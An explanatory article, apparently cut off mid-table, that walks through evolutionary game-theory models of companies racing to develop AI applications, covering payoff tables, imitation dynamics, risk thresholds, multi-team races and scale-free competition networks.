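# Evolutionary game models of AI development races across several application domains

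## What is an AI development race, and how does evolutionary game theory describe it?

An AI development race is a contest in which several teams, usually companies or states, try to be the first to make some application of artificial intelligence work, and the first to succeed takes most of the gain. Each application domain can have its own race. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) lists robotics, face recognition, self-driving cars and genetics among the domains in which companies, nations and regions think they must respond to one another. Some companies are in several races at once. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) notes that many firms compete in several markets while others compete in only a few. The worry in every domain is that a team may get there first by skipping careful work, which takes time.

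Evolutionary game theory is a mathematical method for studying how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with a study of contests between animals. In models of the AI race, the population is a group of development teams, the behaviours are careful and careless work, and a behaviour spreads because teams copy rivals that do well.

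### Two teams and a payoff table

Suppose two companies each build software that drives a car. Before a release, a team can test on closed tracks, work through the rare failures found in simulation, and wait for an outside review. These precautions take money and months, and the team can skip some of them to release sooner. Models of the race reduce this decision to a choice between two actions in each round of development. SAFE means following the precautions and bearing their cost, while UNSAFE means skipping them to move faster. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, such as the contract to supply most carmakers, and partly finished products bring in a smaller income along the way. If a team chooses UNSAFE, a disaster can wipe out its gains, and customers may drop its product once they learn of the shortcuts.

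A payoff is the net value a team gets from an encounter, after subtracting its costs. The payoffs below are illustrative and don't come from a published model. They cover one round and leave out the prize and the risk of disaster. Each entry is the payoff to the team named at the start of the row.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays SAFE** | 3 | 0 |
| **Team plays UNSAFE** | 4 | 1 |

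UNSAFE gives a team 1 more than SAFE whatever its rival does, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival chooses SAFE and 1 instead of 0 if the rival chooses UNSAFE. Both teams therefore have a reason to choose UNSAFE, but if both do, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both chose SAFE. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which pursuing private advantage leaves everyone worse off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes cooperation in its simplest form as accepting a loss to benefit someone else. SAFE fits this description because it lowers the team's own payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3. SAFE is also the collectively preferred action, the one that gives teams the higher average payoff when all of them take it.

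Companies meet more than once, and in a repeated game the same players face the same choice each round and can respond to what happened before. The best-known response is reciprocity, or treating the other side as it has treated you. A conditionally safe team plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs in the table, two conditionally safe teams each earn 3 per round, while two always-unsafe teams each earn 1. When a conditionally safe team meets an always-unsafe team, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, an average of 0.9. The always-unsafe team earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.3. Because exploiting a reciprocator yields far less than the 3 that reciprocators earn from one another, reciprocity can protect cooperation.

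A race undermines this protection. Suppose the team that is ahead after ten rounds wins a prize of 100, or 10 per round, and the teams split it equally if they are level. The always-unsafe team pulls ahead in the first round. Both teams then play UNSAFE and move at the same speed, so the always-unsafe team keeps its lead and wins the whole prize. Its average payoff per round rises to 11.3, while two conditionally safe teams playing each other share the prize and get 8 each. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) reached the same conclusion with a fuller model that includes the risk of disaster. When the prize is large, reciprocal strategies lose because they start by playing safe.

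People seem to reciprocate in a race with repeated rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds, in which an UNSAFE choice advanced a player 1.5 steps and a SAFE choice one step. The most robust predictor of an UNSAFE choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. In the base case of the fullest regressions, an UNSAFE choice by the rival was associated with nearly double the odds that the player would then choose UNSAFE. This finding comes from exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, and the players were individuals rather than firms. It still gives some reason to include conditional strategies in the models.

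### A population that learns by copying

Classical game theory assumes that players reason their way to the best choice. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this leads to an infinite regress even with two players, because each has to work out what the other expects, which depends on what the other believes about the first. Evolutionary models instead assume that players observe one another and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

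The procedure starts with a finite population, often of 100 teams, each with a strategy such as always-safe, always-unsafe or conditionally safe. Every team plays the others, and its average payoff becomes its score, which the literature calls fitness and writes as f. Then the modeller picks two teams at random, A and B. Team A compares the two scores and takes over B's strategy with probability

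1 / (1 + exp(β(f_A − f_B))).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) introduced the function into a model of this kind. If the scores are equal, A copies B half the time. If B did better, the chance is above one half and grows with the gap. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how much the gap matters. At β = 0, A copies B half the time whatever the scores. At very high β, a team almost always copies a more successful rival and almost never copies a less successful one.

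Suppose 50 conditionally safe and 50 always-unsafe teams play the ten-round game without the prize. A conditionally safe team meets 49 others of its own kind and 50 unsafe ones, so its average payoff is (49 × 3 + 50 × 0.9) / 99, or about 1.94. An always-unsafe team averages (50 × 1.3 + 49 × 1) / 99, or about 1.15. With β = 1, an unsafe team that compares itself with a conditionally safe one switches strategy with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.15 − 1.94)), or about 69%. A conditionally safe team that compares itself with an unsafe one switches to the worse strategy 31% of the time. The chance of a switch to the better strategy falls to 52% with β = 0.1 and exceeds 99.9% with β = 10.

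A value of β means little without the unit of payoff, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Published race models use widely different values. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the standard model of the race, mostly uses 0.1, while Cimpeanu and colleagues use 1. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to their participants' behaviour, the best match had β = 0.01 and a good deal of random switching. This suggests that real people copy success much less reliably than the models usually assume.

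Among firms, imitation most plausibly represents the ordinary spread of business practice. For example, a company might shorten its testing after seeing a rival do the same and win funding. The imitation rule assumes that a firm can see both how well a rival is doing and how careful it has been, but firms often keep their safety work private. The rule also leaves out foresight, because teams in these models don't consider what will happen if everyone follows their example.

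### Where the population ends up

Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out. The models therefore add mutation, a small chance that a team adopts a strategy at random, as a firm might after a change of management or as an experiment. If mutation is rare enough, all teams nearly always use the same strategy. Occasionally one team switches to a different strategy, which either disappears or takes over before the next mutation occurs. The chance that it takes over is called its fixation probability.

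For the ten-round game with β = 0.1, Traulsen and Hauert's formulas give a single conditionally safe team among 99 always-unsafe ones a 2.7% chance of converting them all, compared with 1% by pure luck. A single always-unsafe team among 99 conditionally safe ones converts them all about once in 90,000 attempts. In the long run, the population spends more than 99.9% of its time with every team conditionally safe. With β = 0.01, that share drops to 69%, and every team is unsafe for the remaining 31%. These long-run shares of time form the stationary distribution, which most results about the AI race describe. When a study reports that always-unsafe teams dominate, it means that the population spends most of its time with every team always unsafe.

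The shares in the stationary distribution are better evidence of which conduct the incentives favour, and how strongly, than of what a given industry will be doing on a given date. If a single conditionally safe newcomer has a 2.7% chance of taking over an unsafe population, a takeover requires about 37 attempts on average. A real industry may have only a dozen serious firms and a race that lasts a few years.

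A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more against an even mix of the two. In the ten-round game, the conditionally safe strategy earns 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 from one opponent of each kind, and the always-unsafe strategy earns 1.3 + 1 = 2.3, so the conditionally safe strategy is risk-dominant. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population under the Fermi rule, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over from the other than the reverse, whatever the intensity of selection. Comparing payoffs also shows how common a strategy must be before copying spreads it further. In this game, seven conditionally safe teams in a hundred are enough to out-earn the rest.

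Risk dominance and collective preference can favour different strategies, and much of the theory of the AI race is about when they do. With the prize of 100 back in the example, a population of conditionally safe teams still earns more per round than a population of always-unsafe ones, 8 against 6. But against one opponent of each kind, an always-unsafe team earns 11.3 from the conditionally safe opponent and 6 from the always-unsafe one, a total of 17.3, while a conditionally safe team earns 8 + 0.9 = 8.9. Imitation therefore drives the population towards the outcome in which every team earns less. The dilemma zone is the range of conditions in which imitation favours a different action from the collectively preferred one. In the standard model, its location depends on the speed advantage of UNSAFE work and the probability of a disaster.

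### Who meets whom

So far every team has competed with every other. In a network, the teams are nodes, and only some pairs of them are linked. In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, linked teams race against each other and can copy each other. A team's degree is the number of its links. In a square lattice, every team has four neighbours, so all degrees are equal. In a scale-free network, most teams have a few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. The scale-free networks in that study have an average degree of four. The share of teams with a given degree falls with the cube of the degree, so teams with twice as many links are about eight times rarer.

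A multiplex network is a set of networks, called layers, that share the same nodes but may link them differently. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*, give the example of London's transport system, where trains, the underground and buses connect the same places in different ways. For AI developers, one layer could be the race in autonomous driving and another the race in robotics. The same company would be a node in both, perhaps with five rivals in one and a single rival in the other. Merging the layers into one network would keep the number of links but lose which race each belongs to. That loss can matter, since the paper reviews many kinds of collective behaviour that appear neither in the merged network nor in any layer on its own.

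### Where the race models came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, a one-shot game with no population or learning. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between none and full. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It finds that more teams usually mean more danger, as does more enmity between teams, and it separately analyses how the teams' capabilities affect the risk. A footnote mentions that one could use a dynamic process instead of going straight to the equilibrium.

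In their 2019 agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out to model how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards and penalties might change their conduct, which the earlier model did not show. They asked which strategies would emerge in a race and how the outcome would depend on the number of teams, the perceived risk of disaster, and differences in the teams' capacities. They conjectured that strong teams might spend more on safety to be sure of enjoying their lead, while weak teams might cut it to catch up. They also noted that a company with a large budget might work safely and still move faster than a small one that cuts corners. Their own first model could not represent this because its two teams were equal.

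They did not borrow an existing model of another danger because the risks and rewards of an AI race are distributed differently. In climate negotiations, all parties share the risk and each hopes that others will pay to reduce it. In an AI race, the winner gains a large advantage over the rest, and much of the risk falls on the developer that takes it. Nuclear powers, by contrast, are in little direct danger from their own arsenals. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) repeat these contrasts but criticise later models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. Advanced AI may instead support several products side by side, each specialised in different domains.

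The standard model is also limited to a race for supremacy in one domain. Han and colleagues acknowledge in *To regulate or not* that a goal such as general AI would require solving several subproblems, each perhaps with its own race and timescale, but they leave combining these races to future work.

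## When does a race in one domain reward cutting safety?

A race rewards cutting safety when the final prize is large compared with ordinary earnings and disaster is not too likely. Han and colleagues worked out these limits in the standard 2020 model. They also separated the cases in which teams would all do better if nobody cut corners from those in which they would do worse.

### The rules of the race

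Two teams develop the same application, which takes W steps to finish. A team that plays SAFE completes one step per round. A team that plays UNSAFE completes s steps per round, where s > 1 is the speed advantage, so it needs W/s rounds. The first team to finish wins the prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

In each round the teams also share earnings of b from their partly finished products, in proportion to their speeds. A SAFE team pays c per round for its precautions. An UNSAFE team avoids this cost but runs two risks. The first is exposure, which has probability p_fo in each round. Users learn of the shortcuts and the team earns nothing that round, so a rival that has kept its users earns all of b. The second is a disastrous setback, in which the team loses all its gains, including the prize. This has probability p_r for a team that always plays UNSAFE, and the probability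 is proportional to the share of rounds in which a team does so. A team that plays UNSAFE in half the rounds therefore has a setback with probability p_r/2.

Before any setback, a team's payoff for one round is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| **Team plays UNSAFE** | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

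The bottom right entry combines two cases. In the first, neither team's shortcuts are exposed and each team gets b/2. In the second, only the rival's shortcuts are exposed and the team gets all of b.

Most of the published simulations use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If exposure never happens, two SAFE teams each earn 1 per round and two UNSAFE teams each earn 2. When one team is SAFE and the other UNSAFE, the SAFE team earns 0.6 and the UNSAFE team 2.4. Apart from the risk of disaster, both teams gain if they both skip precautions, because the market pays the same total either way and precautions cost money. In this model, only setbacks and exposure give teams a reason to choose SAFE.

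Since fast races end sooner, the model compares average payoffs per round. Two always-safe teams each get half the prize over W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. Two always-unsafe teams each get half over W/s rounds, or sB/(2W). Writing e for the round payoffs in the table above, with the team's own action first (S or U) and its rival's second, the averages are:

| | Against an always-safe team | Against an always-unsafe team |
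|---|---|---|
| **Always-safe** | B/(2W) + e_SS | e_SU |
| **Always-unsafe** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + e_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + e_UU) |

A conditionally safe team does as well as an always-safe team against anyone who plays SAFE. Against an always-unsafe team, it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it wins no prize. Its average payoff per round is then (s/W)[e_SU + (W/s − 1)e_UU], which is almost exactly e_UU in a long race.

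### Early races

In an early race the prize is within reach, so its value per round (B/W) is far larger than ordinary earnings per round (b). With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with ordinary earnings of 4, and leaving out the ordinary earnings barely changes the result.

SAFE is collectively preferred when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

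For risk dominance, what counts is the total from one opponent of each kind. The always-safe strategy gets B/(2W) against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. The always-unsafe strategy gets (1 − p_r)sB/W from the safe opponent and half that from the unsafe one. The condition is therefore B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·3sB/(2W), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, because SAFE is collectively preferred there and imitation leads to it. The range below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where imitation leads to UNSAFE and teams earn more by choosing it. The range between the thresholds is the dilemma zone, where imitation leads to too little safety.

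When the disaster risk p_r is 0.6 and the chance of exposure p_fo is 0.5, two always-safe teams get 51 each per round, including ordinary earnings, and two always-unsafe teams get 30.6 each. When one of each meets, the unsafe team averages 60.5 and the safe team gets 1.8. In simulations with these values, 100 teams and an intensity of selection of 0.1, always-unsafe teams dominated the population. When p_r rose to 0.9, safe and conditionally safe teams took over. Exposure made almost no difference because an exposed team loses only that round's earnings, not the prize.

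The dilemma zone contains two different situations. Below p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here, a team gains by switching to UNSAFE even when every rival is safe. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team would lose by switching alone, so if every team were safe, the industry could stay that way. The paper doesn't make this distinction, but it follows from the payoffs. It matters for policy because above 0.67 teams need only some assurance that the others will be safe, while below it they need a continuing reason not to cheat.

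Even in the compliance zone, an industry that starts out unsafe may stay unsafe for a long time. At p_r = 0.9, one safe team among 99 unsafe ones earns less than they do because it never wins a prize. Imitation starts to favour safety only once about 16 teams in the hundred are safe. Applying the fixation formula to the published payoffs gives a lone safe team about one chance in a thousand of converting the rest, a tenth of its chance if payoffs had no effect on imitation. The simulations still end up safe because a lone unsafe team is far less likely to convert a safe industry.

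A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. At s = 3 they are 0.67 and 0.89, so UNSAFE spreads over a wider range of risks, but the teams also collectively prefer it over more of that range. The width of the dilemma zone between the thresholds falls from 0.44 to 0.22.

That result, and the innovation zone itself, depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe teams win the same prize as two safe ones in fewer rounds, and the average treats the time saved as if they could immediately start another race worth as much. If a domain offers a single prize and teams count their total winnings from it, two safe teams share B, while two unsafe teams share B discounted by the risk of losing it. SAFE is then collectively preferred at any positive p_r, so the innovation zone disappears. The risk-dominance threshold becomes 2/3 whatever the speed advantage, so the dilemma zone runs from 0 to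 2/3. Which version fits depends on whether a fast developer has another comparable race to enter, which a one-domain model can't determine.

### Late races

In a late race, the prize is so distant that ordinary earnings outweigh it. Han and colleagues mostly use W = 1,000,000, which makes the prize worth 0.01 per round. Speed then matters only because it affects each team's share of b, and exposure, which had little effect before, becomes important.

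Without the prize, SAFE is collectively preferred when e_SS > (1 − p_r)e_UU, or

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The always-safe strategy is risk-dominant over always-unsafe when e_SS + e_SU > (1 − p_r)(e_US + e_UU), or

p_r > 1 − (e_SS + e_SU)/(e_US + e_UU).

Both conditions set a minimum risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues reverse the inequality signs in the preprint of their 2022 paper, although they correctly describe SAFE as preferred above that minimum. The payoffs confirm the direction of the inequalities given in 2020. Their formula for risk dominance also holds only when p_fo = 0.

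The conditionally safe strategy has a lower bar. Against an always-unsafe team it soon earns e_UU per round, so it is risk-dominant when e_SS + e_UU > 2(1 − p_r)e_UU. This puts its threshold at exactly half the threshold for collective preference. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the formulas give these minimum values of p_r:

| Exposure probability | SAFE collectively preferred | Always-safe beats always-unsafe | Conditionally safe beats always-unsafe |
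|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 |

If a population contains only always-safe and always-unsafe teams, the dilemma changes direction where the first two thresholds cross, at p_fo ≈ 0.18. Below that point, imitation produces too little safety. For example, with no exposure and p_r = 0.6, teams would earn 1 each if all were safe and 0.8 if all were unsafe, yet always-unsafe is risk-dominant. Above that point, imitation produces too much safety. At p_fo = 0.3 and p_r = 0.4, teams would earn 1.09 each if all were unsafe, but imitation leads them to always-safe, which earns them 1. Exposure has this effect because an unsafe team's lost customers go to its rival. A safe team gains from this, whereas two unsafe teams mostly exchange customers and lose them entirely only when both are exposed at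 once.

Han and colleagues conclude more simply that the dilemma in a late race calls for more risk-taking, not more safety. The conditionally safe teams in their population beat always-unsafe teams at risk levels well below the point where SAFE becomes collectively preferred. In their account, less monitoring would raise the teams' average payoff when p_r is low, and an intermediate level would be best when p_r is high. They also consider a case where a team caught acting unsafely loses its earnings for many later rounds. This changes nothing in an early race, and in a late race it works as if unsafe teams were always caught.

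"Early" and "late" are the ends of a continuous range. At p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.1, the payoffs imply that the conditionally safe strategy becomes risk-dominant over always-unsafe once the race is longer than about 2,900 steps, while the always-safe strategy does so only after about 22,000 steps. Between those lengths, safety can spread only if teams are prepared to drop it when a rival acts unsafely.

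### What conditionally safe teams contribute

The threat to answer UNSAFE with UNSAFE works when the rival still has something to lose, as it does in a late race. There, an always-unsafe team earns 2.4 per round against an always-safe team's 0.6, and this can continue for a million steps. Against a conditionally safe team, it has that advantage for only one round, after which both teams earn 2 per round before accounting for setbacks. In an early race, the conditionally safe team has already lost the prize after the first round, so it does hardly better than an always-safe team, and both strategies have the same threshold of 1 − 1/(3s).

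In a late race with only always-safe and always-unsafe teams, the population spends 69% of its time unsafe. Adding the conditionally safe strategy cuts that to about 3%. These figures come from a calculation with the model's payoffs, for 100 teams, an intensity of selection of 0.1, no exposure and p_r = 0.6.

Much of the improvement comes from a questionable entry in the payoff table. Under the model's rule, a team that plays UNSAFE more often is more likely to suffer a setback. A conditionally safe team facing an always-unsafe one plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, yet its payoff includes no risk of a setback. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the risk as depending on omissions by the winning team, which would exempt a losing team. This exemption is hard to defend in a late race, where both companies sell unsafe products for years and it hardly matters who wins. If the conditionally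 safe team bears the same risk as its rival, the unsafe share of time in the example is 29% instead of 3%. The risk-dominance threshold for conditional safety also doubles, which makes it equal to the threshold for collective preference. Conditional safety still helps, but it no longer makes teams more cautious than is good for them, and the argument for encouraging risk in late races loses much of its support.

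Frequent exposure also makes retaliation a poor policy. When users abandon an unsafe team, an always-safe rival collects all the earnings, but a conditionally safe rival has started cutting safety too and loses users of its own. With the values used here, the always-safe strategy has the lower threshold once p_fo exceeds about 0.38.

### More than two teams

With N teams in the race, the early threshold for collective preference stays at 1 − 1/s, because safe and unsafe groups both divide the prize N ways. Risk dominance changes a great deal. A safe team wins a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe as well, and the share is then B/N. An unsafe team splits the prize only with other unsafe teams, so it gets all of B if it is the only one, B/2 if there are two, and so on. Adding up over every possible make-up of the group, safety is risk-dominant when 1/N > (1 − p_r)s(1 + 1/2 +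 ... + 1/N), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N)).

With two teams this gives the earlier result, since 2 × 1.5 = 3. For s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. In a population that is half safe, a team with one rival has an even chance of a fully safe race, but a team with four rivals has a one in sixteen chance. As teams are added, the dilemma zone grows to cover nearly every risk above 0.33.

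In late races, adding teams also lowers what each safe team earns, because the total market value, b, is held fixed. Each of N safe teams earns b/N and pays c for precautions, so SAFE can be collectively preferred only if b exceeds Nc. If b were 4 and c were 1, five safe teams would earn 0.8 each, less than they spend on precautions. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 in their five-team simulations. This obstacle would be smaller if new entrants enlarged the market or could share the cost of testing.

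*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion about crowded early races. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting system is more dangerous. This agreement lends the conclusion some support because firms in this model choose a mix of speed and safety and don't learn by imitation.

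*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the race in groups of two to five, using the N-team round payoffs with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. From three to five players, the rate of UNSAFE choices did not rise steadily, and the pattern differed between models. The study was exploratory, and prompted models don't form a population in which players copy successful strategies, so it tests how particular agents respond to the incentives more than it tests the formula.

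### Whose losses count

In the model, a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues relax this assumption by making a safe team lose a fraction of its own payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. In early races the results hardly change, because a safe team that has lost the race has little payoff to lose. In late races UNSAFE becomes more common, because staying safe no longer protects a team.

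That extension leaves out the harm that two unsafe teams do to each other. If each team's disaster strikes independently and wipes out both teams' gains, an always-unsafe pair keeps its gains with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. For s = 1.5, SAFE then becomes collectively preferred in an early race at p_r = 0.18 instead of 0.33, and risk-dominant at 0.71 instead of 0.78. The first threshold falls more than the second, so the dilemma zone between them widens.

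The paper measures social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out the public. If outsiders lose h times as much as the team in a disaster, the early threshold above which SAFE is better for developers and outsiders together becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5, it is 0.17 when outsiders lose as much as the team and 0.03 when they lose nine times as much. The threshold for imitation stays at 0.78, because the teams don't bear those losses. For an application that can injure many people, most of the innovation zone therefore belongs to the dilemma zone, and the advice to leave races in the innovation zone alone should be limited to products whose failures mainly hurt their makers.

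The risk of a shared disaster can also produce restraint if firms look ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a standstill to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race as fast as they can. When it is high, pacing can be sustained but racing cannot. In pacing, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be sustained. These ranges follow the same order as the three zones of Han and colleagues, but the middle one is less bleak because the outcome depends on the firms' expectations instead of being forced by imitation. Restraint requires each firm to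 see what the other has built. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Cutting corners only occasionally

Against a safe rival, the published strategies either always skip safety or never do, but real teams can skip just a few tests. This exposes a weakness in the compliance zone, because a team can gain by playing UNSAFE only briefly. In an early race of 100 steps with s = 1.5, a team that plays UNSAFE for the first two rounds and SAFE from then on finishes one round ahead of an always-safe rival and takes the whole prize. Since it played UNSAFE in only 2 of 99 rounds, it bears about a fiftieth of p_r. Even at p_r = 0.9, its average payoff is about 100 per round, roughly double what each team gets when both always play SAFE.

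A conditionally safe rival would prevent this. It answers the two UNSAFE rounds with two of its own, catches up after the third round, and shares the prize. Conditional safety is therefore useful in early races in a way that the three-strategy model cannot capture. It fails against teams that never stop cutting corners, but it removes the advantage of cutting them briefly. How much real teams could rely on it depends on whether the risk of disaster rises only in proportion to the number of shortcuts, because one missing test may be enough to cause a disaster.

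### Knowing the risk

Teams in the model imitate strategies based on their average payoffs, which already account for the risk of disaster. In the example with p_r = 0.6, an unsafe team facing a safe rival has an average payoff of 60.5 because it earns an average of 151.2 in four races out of ten and nothing in the other six. A company that watches a handful of competitors sees only their individual outcomes. If disasters tend to come late, it sees only the 151.2 and may copy a strategy that will ruin it. A population could then behave as though it were in the innovation zone when the true risk puts it in the compliance zone.

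People also respond less sharply to stated risks than the thresholds suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han gave 338 participants the round payoffs above, without exposure, and set the maximum setback probability at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants could see their own accumulated risk. The frequency of UNSAFE choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% conditions, and a separate measure of attitudes to risk did not predict who would choose UNSAFE. With strong selection, the evolutionary model fitted to the experiment predicts a clear change between those conditions. At 60%, the most successful strategy starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival, while at 90% it is the conditionally safe strategy. Han and colleagues' original three strategies don't include the one that starts with UNSAFE.

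In the study by Pham and colleagues, language models playing the race often recalled its rules but miscalculated the expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic sometimes changed their choices. Even if a threshold of 0.78 is mathematically exact, it can be a poor guide to the level of risk at which a particular team will slow down.

### Does the winner take everything?

Several companies sell competing chatbots and coding assistants, and the one that releases a feature first doesn't usually drive out the others. If a domain works like this, the runner-up keeps part of the prize. Han, Leibo and colleagues raised this point as a general criticism of race models, and we can use the payoffs above to see how much it matters.

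Let the winner of an early race receive a share w of the prize and the loser the rest. Two safe teams still split it equally, so the threshold for collective preference stays at 1 − 1/s. An always-safe team that loses now gets (1 − w)B/W per round instead of nothing, and the risk-dominance threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − (1.5 − w)/(s(w + 0.5)).

When the winner takes the whole prize (w = 1), this is the published result. For s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.60 when the winner gets three quarters of the prize, and to 0.45 when it gets 60%. If both teams get half, the threshold is 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears. A race may therefore be fast and risky without creating a conflict between the teams' private and common interests, provided that the runner-up still gets a large share of the prize.

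The published payoffs also assume that when an unsafe winner suffers a disaster, its prize disappears and the safe team that came second gets nothing. In many markets, customers would turn to the surviving supplier instead. If the safe team receives the prize, its risk-dominance threshold for s = 1.5 drops to 0.54, even in a winner-takes-all race. This would require the safe company to stay solvent long enough to collect the prize, and the public to remain willing to buy such a product from anyone after the disaster.

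Fudenberg and Koh drop the final prize. Both firms earn profits throughout the race, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Racing remains an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low or moderate, so giving the runner-up a share of the profits does not by itself remove the pressure to hurry. That pressure depends on how much a firm loses by being slightly behind. The loss may be small in a domain where customers can easily use several products, but a contract to supply every carmaker would come close to the winner-takes-all case.

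## What changes when some teams are in many more races than others?

A company that competes in many races has many chances to win a prize, and many rivals can see how well it does. In 2022, Cimpeanu and colleagues put the standard race on a network and found in simulations that when some teams are in many more races than others, the whole population can move towards SAFE in conditions where equally connected teams would end up unsafe. This result depends heavily on how one adds up a team's earnings.

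### A race on every link

Every link in the study is a separate two-team race with its own prize. Each race uses the standard model's payoffs, and a team's score is its total payoff across all its links. Teams are either always-safe or always-unsafe, with no conditionally safe teams, and each treats all its rivals alike. Teams start with random strategies, then copy their neighbours one at a time under the Fermi rule.

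When the intensity of selection is 1 and total payoffs run to hundreds or thousands, copying is almost deterministic. A team that earns 10 less than its neighbour copies that neighbour with a probability of 99.995%.

Cimpeanu and colleagues compare four networks. In the complete graph, each of 100 teams races all the others. The square lattice has 32 rows of 32 teams and wraps around at the edges, so every team has the same number of rivals. The other two are scale-free networks of 1,000 teams. In the Barabási–Albert (BA) network, each newcomer links to two existing teams and favours those that already have many links, so some early arrivals grow into hubs. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) network, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the teams at both ends. Hubs form here too, because a team with many links is more likely to be at one end of the chosen link.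 Each newcomer also forms a triangle with the two teams it joins, which makes the network highly clustered, meaning that two rivals of the same team are often rivals of each other.

The researchers generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran every setting 25 times on each network. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, in each of which a team got, on average, one chance to copy a neighbour.

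### Even and uneven networks

Results on the lattice barely differ from those on the complete graph. In early races, a little safe development survives near the top of the dilemma zone, and giving each team eight rivals instead of four changes almost nothing.

The payoffs show why safe teams gain little from being next to one another. Suppose a straight boundary separates a block of safe teams from a block of unsafe ones, in an early race with a setback probability p_r of 0.5. A safe team on the boundary has three safe rivals and one unsafe rival, and earns 155 per round. The unsafe team facing it has three unsafe rivals and one safe rival, and earns 190. Because the unsafe team earns more, the safe team copies it, and the safe block shrinks.

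Scale-free networks, in which a few teams are in many more races than the rest, reduce unsafe development in most conditions, and DMS networks reduce it more than BA networks. In early races, safe development appears over a much wider range of setback probabilities than on the lattice. The dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear. Scale-free networks don't improve the outcome in the lower part of the zone, where the risk is only just high enough for teams to collectively prefer SAFE. At setback probabilities of 0.5 and 0.65, DMS networks, which are clustered, do clearly better than BA networks.

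The results for late races are more mixed. When exposure is frequent and the risk of disaster is low, teams on a complete graph are more cautious than is good for them. On scale-free networks UNSAFE survives, which corrects much of this excess caution. But some unsafe play also persists there at higher risks, where SAFE is collectively preferred and teams on a complete graph would have adopted it.

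### Why hubs lead

The following payoffs, per round on a single link, come from the published formulas. They cover the four settings that Cimpeanu and colleagues examine most closely, with an exposure probability of 0.5 in early races and 0.6 in late ones.

| Race and setback probability | Collectively preferred | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
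|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 0.5 | SAFE | 51 | 1.8 | 75.6 | 38.3 |
| Early, 0.1 | UNSAFE | 51 | 1.8 | 136.1 | 68.9 |
| Late, 0.3 | SAFE | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
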